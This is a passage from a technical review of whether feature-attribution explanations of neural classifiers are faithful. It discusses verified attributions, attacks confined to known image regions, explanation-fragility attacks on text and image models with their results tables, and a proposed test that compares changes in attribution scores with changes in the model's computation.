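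The guarantee covers the search, but not the accuracy of the score. Each computed overlap is an upper bound on the true one, and the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low. If the true overlaps are 3 and 1 but the computed ones are 5 and 4, a part that should score 2 scores 1. Tighter bounds still improved the results on MNIST, where the average overlap fell from 4.58 with the crudest method to 1.55 with the best combination, and the deletion score improved from 0.148 to 0.089.

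Fel and colleagues also prove that EVA finds the best possible set for Robustness-S once the set is large enough to contain every feature that the closest adversarial example changes. The proof assumes exact overlaps and a single closest adversarial example. The guarantee has little practical value, because the closest example usually changes almost every pixel slightly. In that case, the guarantee covers only sets that include nearly the whole image, and sets that large contain much the same pixels under any ranking.

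| Measure (lower is better) | Greedy-AS | EVA | EVA with random sampling | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: Robustness-S | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.067 | 0.071 |
| MNIST: deletion | 0.260 | 0.089 | 0.101 | 0.193 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10): Robustness-S | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10): deletion | 0.205 | 0.164 | 0.184 | 0.171 |

Fel and colleagues attribute Greedy-AS's lead on Robustness-S to its use of PGD, the same attack the test uses. The version of EVA that samples random changes, with no guarantee, does slightly better than the verified version on Robustness-S and slightly worse on deletion, so the guarantee adds little to these results. EVA's main practical benefit is speed, as it took 1.3 seconds to produce 500 MNIST explanations and Greedy-AS took 335 seconds.

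The deletion results also conflict with those of Hsieh and colleagues. Both groups used a random filler, but Greedy-AS had the best deletion score in the MNIST tests by Hsieh and colleagues and the worst of all the methods in the tests by Fel and colleagues. The two groups used different networks, and Fel and colleagues scored blocks of pixels instead of single pixels.

Verification does not yet work for large networks. For ImageNet, Fel and colleagues estimated the limits up to the second-to-last layer by sampling and verified only the rest, so the result is no longer guaranteed. Yin and colleagues computed word scores from verified limits for their LSTM but could not do so for BERT. On SST-2, these scores were barely better than gradient × input (a smallest change of 4.317 against 4.327, where lower is better).

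Verification is feasible for small transformers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, developed the first method and report that its bounds consistently reflect the importance of words in sentiment analysis. A bound for changes to a single word is a lower bound on Robustness-S for that word, so combining it with an attack could bracket the true value. But progress has been slow. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) still tests sentiment classifiers with at most six layers, half as many as BERT-base, and changes one word at a time.

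### Recovering a known region

Another kind of experiment explains the prediction after the attack, which avoids the problem of features that are vulnerable but unused. The experimenter confines the attack to a known region, so the new label depends on the changes made there. A faithful explanation of the new label should highlight that region.

In *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) started with 112 of their own photographs and attacked up to ten regions in each, one at a time, until the image classifier Inception v3 labelled the photograph "wolf spider". This gave 608 adversarial examples. They ranked three explanation methods from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) by how well the highlighted pixels overlapped the attacked region. LIME had an average rank of 1.36, guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals) 2.06, and the plain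 gradient 2.58.

LIME had an advantage because the attacked regions were image segments and LIME highlights whole segments, while gradient scores are usually scattered over separate pixels. Hoedt, Praher and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing adversarial examples to investigate the plausibility of explanations*, therefore averaged the gradient scores within each segment. They also let the attack change the whole image, then kept only the changes in the explanation's three top-ranked segments and counted how often the label still flipped. The table gives the percentages for irregular segments, which follow the shapes in the image, and for rectangles.

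| Network and segments | LIME | Guided backpropagation | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, irregular | 68.5 | 60.2 | 57.8 | 52.2 |
| AlexNet, rectangles | 41.1 | 43.8 | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| ResNet-50, irregular | 44.7 | 36.2 | 27.1 | 27.2 |
| ResNet-50, rectangles | 17.5 | 17.6 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| Inception v3, irregular | 40.9 | 27.9 | 26.5 | 28.1 |
| Inception v3, rectangles | 15.1 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 15.0 |

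LIME's clear lead disappears with rectangles, so that lead depends on how the experimenter divides the image. All the rates are lower with rectangles, partly because three segments are a smaller share of the image (3 of 16, against 3 of about 11).

Hoedt and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle to find the parts of an input that matter. Low percentages alone don't prove this, because for many images there may be no three segments that would be enough. Their comparison with a simple baseline, which keeps the segments the attack changed most, is more useful. The explanation methods don't have access to that information. On images, they generally did about as well as the baseline or better. On a network that detects singing in music, LIME did worse. Keeping its top three of 20 segments flipped 32% of the predictions in one direction and 41% in the other.

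They also ran a test with a clearer right answer, using examples in which changing one segment was enough to flip the label. For the singing detector, LIME ranked that segment first in fewer than half of the 52 cases. For Inception v3, every method missed the segment most of the time. These are poor results, although a random choice among 20 segments would be right only 5% of the time.

A faithful explanation can still miss the attacked region. Göpfert and colleagues point out that the attack only changes the balance between two labels, and that pixels outside the region can still support the new one. If unchanged parts of a picture already supply most of the evidence for "wolf spider" and the attack adds only the last bit, a faithful list of everything that supports the label could rank the attacked region low. It would be better to measure how much each segment's score for a fixed label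 changes between the original and attacked images, because most of that change should come from the altered region.

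## Attacks that change the explanation and keep the prediction

An explanation attack searches for a small change to the input that keeps the predicted label but changes the importance scores as much as possible. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) introduced the idea for image classifiers in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They found changes too small for people to notice that kept the label but produced a substantially different heat map of importance scores. Researchers usually treat a successful attack as evidence against the explanation method, because they assume that a model reaches the same label for two similar inputs in the same way.

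### Integrated gradients and LIME

Words can't change imperceptibly, so attacks on text replace them with near-synonyms. Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, adapted TextFooler to change the explanation while keeping the prediction. Their version still replaces words in order of leave-one-out score, but it discards any text that changes the predicted label. It then keeps the remaining text whose scores differ most from the original scores.

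They measure this distance in two ways. One is the length of the difference between the two lists of scores. The other compares where in the sentence the scores are centred:

centre = Σ t × iₜ / Σ iₜ

where iₜ is the score of the word at position t. With scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at positions 0, 1 and 2, the centre is 0.5, and reversing the scores moves it to 1.5. (When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the centre can jump for no good reason.)

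Sinha and colleagues attacked integrated gradients and LIME on three classifiers: DistilBERT, RoBERTa, and a BERT model they had trained on TextFooler's adversarial examples to make it more resistant. They report that the rank correlation between the old and new scores drops by over 20% when fewer than 10% of the words change on average. The table gives correlations for such texts, using the first distance measure. For comparison, the "random" columns give the correlations when the attack picks a candidate text without using its scores.

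| Scores and dataset | DistilBERT: attack | DistilBERT: random | RoBERTa: attack | RoBERTa: random | Resistant BERT: attack | Resistant BERT: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, news topics (AG News) | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| LIME, film reviews (SST-2) | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

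Much of the drop happens without any search for damaging texts. For DistilBERT on SST-2, the correlation for integrated gradients falls by 0.35 under attack and by 0.20 with random candidates. A faithful method's scores should also change somewhat, because the attack starts by replacing the words whose deletion affects the output most.

The LIME results need extra caution. LIME samples its deletions at random, so two runs on the same text can produce different explanations. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that found LIME's explanations uncertain for reasons like this. Without a second run on the unaltered text, we can't tell how much of the drop comes from random sampling. Sinha and colleagues also report identical SST-2 figures for LIME under two measures, rank correlation and the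 overlap between the top halves of the two rankings, so at least one set is presumably a mistake.

The altered texts were also less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model (here GPT-2) predicts a text, rose from 131 for the original SST-2 sentences to 287 for the altered versions chosen to attack DistilBERT.

### Attention weights

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, include attention weights among the explanations they attack. They also use a different method to choose which words to replace, blanking each word in turn and measuring how much this changes the explanation rather than the output. Starting with the words that change the explanation most, the attack tries 15 near-synonyms for each and keeps the one that changes the scores most without changing the label. They measure the distance between two explanations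 as Manna and Sett later did, but with the Pearson correlation, which takes into account the size of the scores as well as their order.

They attacked six kinds of classifier: a convolutional network, an LSTM, an LSTM with one attention layer, and three transformers (BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet). The five datasets contained news topics, short film reviews, long film reviews, Yelp reviews, and news articles labelled reliable or unreliable. They computed gradient scores and integrated gradients for all six classifiers, and attention weights for the four that have them. The attack could change up to 40% of the words.

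Every kind of score was vulnerable, and the attack always beat random substitution. For the plain gradient and integrated gradients, no type of classifier was significantly more robust than the others. Attention weights seemed more stable in the transformers than in the LSTM. Ivankay and colleagues then attacked each of BERT's 144 attention heads separately, changing up to 20% of the words. Heads in the same layer were about equally stable, but heads in later layers tended to be less stable than those in earlier ones.

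Stable attention in a transformer may be weak evidence that the attention explains anything. Suppose a head gives the separator a weight of 0.90 and three words 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. After an attack, the separator still has 0.90 but the words have 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. The ranking of the words has reversed, yet the Pearson correlation over the four tokens is above 0.99 because the separator dominates it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT puts very large weights on separators. A comparison that includes them can therefore make a head look stable when its weights on the words are not. Ivankay and colleagues warn that estimating the stability of all the heads together isn't useful because the effects would average out. A heat map averaged over heads could be stable for this reason alone.

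Some of their altered texts are also only loosely similar to the originals. In a news item about Romania's hopes for an American base, the attack changed "rumsfeld" to "clinton" and "location" to "places", among other changes. The correlation between the integrated gradients before and after the attack was −0.07, while the probability of the label "world news" only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. But the altered item names a different politician, so a classifier might reasonably use its words differently.

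Which synonym an attack used mattered more than which word it replaced. Replacing words in random order with the most damaging synonyms worked better than following the explanation-based order with random synonyms. Attacks designed for one classifier and one kind of score also worked on others, though less well. Ivankay and colleagues compiled fixed lists of common replacements, such as "cinematographic" for "movie" and "whopping" for "great", which lowered the correlations without access to the classifier under attack. If "a whopping movie" changes several kinds of scores in several classifiers, it seems more likely that the classifiers process the new phrase differently than that each method fails in its own way.

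The same group tried to account for the size of the edit in Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. A text's fragility is now

k = largest value of (distance between explanations / distance between texts)

over similar texts with the same label. They also let a language model suggest replacements that fit the context. In "press the delete key", their new attack changed "press" to "hit", which gave a correlation of −0.05 and a k of 30. The old one had changed it to "newspaper", with a correlation of 0.6 and a k of only 1.1, because that edit altered the meaning far more. For most combinations of classifier, score and dataset, the new attack raised the overall estimate of fragility by 30% to 50% when they measured distance by meaning.

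Dividing the change in the explanation by the size of the edit is an improvement, but a separate model of sentence meaning measures that size. "Press" and "hit" may be close in meaning for that model and for people, but far apart for the classifier being explained.

### The same label for different reasons

Ju and colleagues' main objection is that a model can keep its prediction while changing its reasoning. Ordinary adversarial examples show that a network can treat two nearly identical inputs very differently, even though people tend to solve similar problems in similar ways. An unchanged label is weak evidence that the reasoning stayed the same. With two labels, even a classifier that chose between them at random would repeat its answer half the time. If the network's reasoning did change, a faithful explanation has to change too, and the attack would count that as a failure.

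To show that this can happen, they needed a way to see which words a model was using without relying on any explanation method. They built a two-stage classifier. An extractor selects some of the words in the text, and a second network predicts the label from those words alone. The extractor selected 20% of the words in SST-2 sentences and 40% in MNLI, the inference task. Accuracy was 85.6% on SST-2 and about 66% on MNLI.

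They then modified TextFooler to keep the label and make the new selection as different as possible from the old one, counting a word and its synonym as the same. They measured the overlap with an F1 score, where 1 means the same words and 0 means no words in common.

| Share of words changed | Overlap on SST-2 | Overlap on the two MNLI test sets | SST-2 texts with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|---|
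| 10% | 0.32 | 0.43 and 0.52 | 31.8% |
| 20% | 0.18 | 0.37 and 0.43 | 50.5% |

For about a third of the SST-2 sentences, changing a tenth of the words made the second network base the same label on entirely different words. A correct explanation of that network would have to change too.

The experiment shows that a changed explanation can be correct, but it doesn't show how often this was the case in the attacks on ordinary classifiers, for two reasons. First, the extractor must either keep a word or drop it. If two words are almost tied for the last place, a tiny disturbance can replace one with the other, while an ordinary classifier would only shift a little influence between them. In a sentence of 12 tokens, 20% is only two or three words, so two or three such replacements can change the whole selection. Second, the extractor reads the whole sentence. It might detect the same negative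 tone in both versions and pass this on by selecting different negative words, in which case part of the reasoning would be the same.

### Keeping more than the label fixed

An obvious reply to Ju and colleagues is that attacks should keep more than the label fixed. As steps in this direction, they suggest using models that resist adversarial examples and leaving out low-confidence predictions. *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models (2022)*, a master's thesis from Oxford, defines the target of an attack more strictly, as inputs that give similar outputs "using similar features" but have different explanations.

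In some published examples, a drop in confidence clearly helps explain why the scores change. Sinha and colleagues changed "a sometimes tedious film" to "a occasionally exasperating flick", and DistilBERT's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.98 to 0.57, or from 3.9 to 0.3 in logits. The label is the same, but nearly all of the evidence for it has gone, so there is no reason to expect the same scores. On average, DistilBERT's confidence on SST-2 fell from 0.97 to 0.82 after four substitutions.

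However, RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 0.98 on all three datasets no matter how many words the attack changed, and its scores still changed about as much as DistilBERT's. Selecting only confident predictions would therefore not remove the effect.

Experiments disagree on whether training a model to resist attacks also makes its explanations more stable. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the resistant BERT had the least stable integrated gradients of the three models, but the experiment included no ordinary BERT for comparison, so the training may not be the cause. In *DARE* (2023), which studied biomedical text classifiers, adversarial training made the scores significantly more stable, and FAR, a method that trains a network to have stable scores, did better still. But stable scores aren't necessarily faithful, because a developer can train for stability directly, just as a developer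 can train a classifier to display harmless-looking attention weights.

The most recent attack of this kind aims to keep the predicted probability almost constant. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, attacked two image classifiers trained on ImageNet: a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-B16), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. For each image, they find the classifier's second choice of label and take the picture it most confidently assigns to that label. They then blend the parts of that picture with the highest scores into the original:

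new value = (1 − α) × original value + α × value from the other picture

with α between 0.03 and 0.15. The attack takes a single step and needs only the classifier's predictions and explanations. It changed gradient scores, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP much more than random noise did, and it had a stronger effect on the transformer.

Pesce and colleagues measure the total change in the scores as a percentage of their original size, which can make a change look more serious than it is. With two labels, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit. If p rises from 0.98 to 0.99, this factor falls from about 0.020 to 0.010. Every score then halves, which counts as a change of 50%, although the heat map has the same pattern. This matters if the scores explain the probability, as the paper's formulas imply. Pesce and colleagues believe the attack would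 also work on text, but they tested it only on images and did not attack the transformer's attention weights.

Even an identical logit doesn't guarantee identical reasoning. Take the linear classifier again:

| Text | First adjective | Second adjective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a superb and pleasant film" | superb: 2.0 | pleasant: 0.1 | 2.1 |
| "a fine and delightful film" | fine: 0.1 | delightful: 2.0 | 2.1 |

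Both replacements are near-synonyms, and the label, probability and logit stay the same. The exact contributions swap, however, so even a perfectly faithful explanation changes and the attack succeeds.

Comparing internal states would catch this case only if the comparison looked at each word's contribution before the classifier adds them up, because the two texts have identical states after that. In a deep network, requiring only the last layer to match is therefore not much stricter than requiring the output to match. Requiring every layer to match at every position would be far stricter, but few word substitutions would pass, and someone would still have to decide how much difference to allow. That limit is hard to set because a small difference in one direction may affect the next layer more than a large difference in another.

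If the internal states were close by a good measure and the scores still changed a lot, that would be real evidence against the scores. Gradients can behave this way. For the function

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the output by only 0.003, but the gradient goes from 11 to −9. Each gradient correctly describes the slope at its own point, and neither describes how much x matters over any useful range. Mishra and colleagues report that researchers who worked on images traced successful attacks to geometric properties of networks, such as the shape of the decision boundary. The argument is weaker for text, because replacing a word moves its vector a long way instead of by a tiny step.

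Holding the output fixed is a stricter condition for a generative model than for a sentiment classifier, because a generative model outputs a probability for each of many thousands of tokens. But the condition still constrains only the end of the computation. Work on generative models has tested stability differently. For example, *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution* uses a random-noise test, which measures how much the scores usually vary, not how far an attacker could push them.

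### Wanting scores to stay and wanting them to move

Explanation attacks test whether the scores stay the same when the prediction does, while adversarial sensitivity tests whether they change when an attack flips the prediction. Both tests would be reasonable if the predicted label showed whether the model's reasoning had changed, but neither checks whether it does.

The two demands can require the scores to stay the same after a large change in the logit and to change after a small one. An edit that lowers the logit from 3.5 to 1.5 keeps the label, so the scores are supposed to stay the same. An edit that lowers it from 0.1 to −0.1 flips the label, so the scores are supposed to change, even though the first edit changed the logit ten times as much. The label depends on which side of zero the logit falls, so whether it flips is not a reliable measure of how much the model's use of the words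 has changed.

A method can get perfect scores on both tests using only the classifier's answer, so requiring both doesn't solve the problem. The earlier program, which gives each word a permanent random number and reverses the signs when the label flips, can do this if it scores positions instead of words. Word substitutions that keep the label then leave its scores unchanged, for a correlation of 1. Substitutions that flip the label reverse the scores completely, for an adversarial sensitivity of 1.

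### What a joint test would need

A test that combined the two would have to find out separately whether the computation changed. There are then four possible results:

| | Scores stay similar | Scores change a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Computation stays similar | As expected of a faithful method | Evidence against the method |
| Computation changes a lot | Evidence against the method | As expected of a faithful method |

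The results in the right-hand column look the same to an explanation attack, and those in the left-hand column look the same to a test of adversarial sensitivity. With many edits of different kinds, a researcher could compute

match = rank correlation between (change in scores) and (change in computation)

separately for edits that keep the label and edits that flip it, always explaining the same label. The program that scores positions would then get no credit, because its scores for a fixed label never change. A high match would still be only a necessary condition, since scores can change by the right amount and end up on the wrong words.

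Measuring the change in computation is the hard part. If the measure uses gradients or word removal, the test will favour explanation methods that do the same. One way to avoid this is to use Ju and colleagues' two-stage classifier, because its selected words are visible. A researcher could run LIME or integrated gradients on it and check whether the top-ranked words change when the selected words do. Ju and colleagues used the classifier only to show that the selected words can change while the label stays the same.

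Planted shortcuts can also show whether an edit should change the explanation when the label stays the same. With Bastings and colleagues' conditional shortcut, one can choose a review whose ordinary words already support the label that the shortcut gives. Replacing the token that activates the shortcut then keeps the label but makes the classifier rely on those ordinary words, so the scores should change. Replacing an irrelevant word also keeps the label, but the scores should stay the same. An explanation attack would treat both edits alike because neither changes the label.

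For an ordinary network, a researcher could copy the internal state at one position from the run on the original text into the run on the altered text and record how the output changes. Repeating this across positions and layers would show where the two runs differ in ways that affect the output. But the network may never produce the resulting mixture of states by itself, so this measure has the same problem with unfamiliar internal states that removal scores have with unfamiliar inputs.
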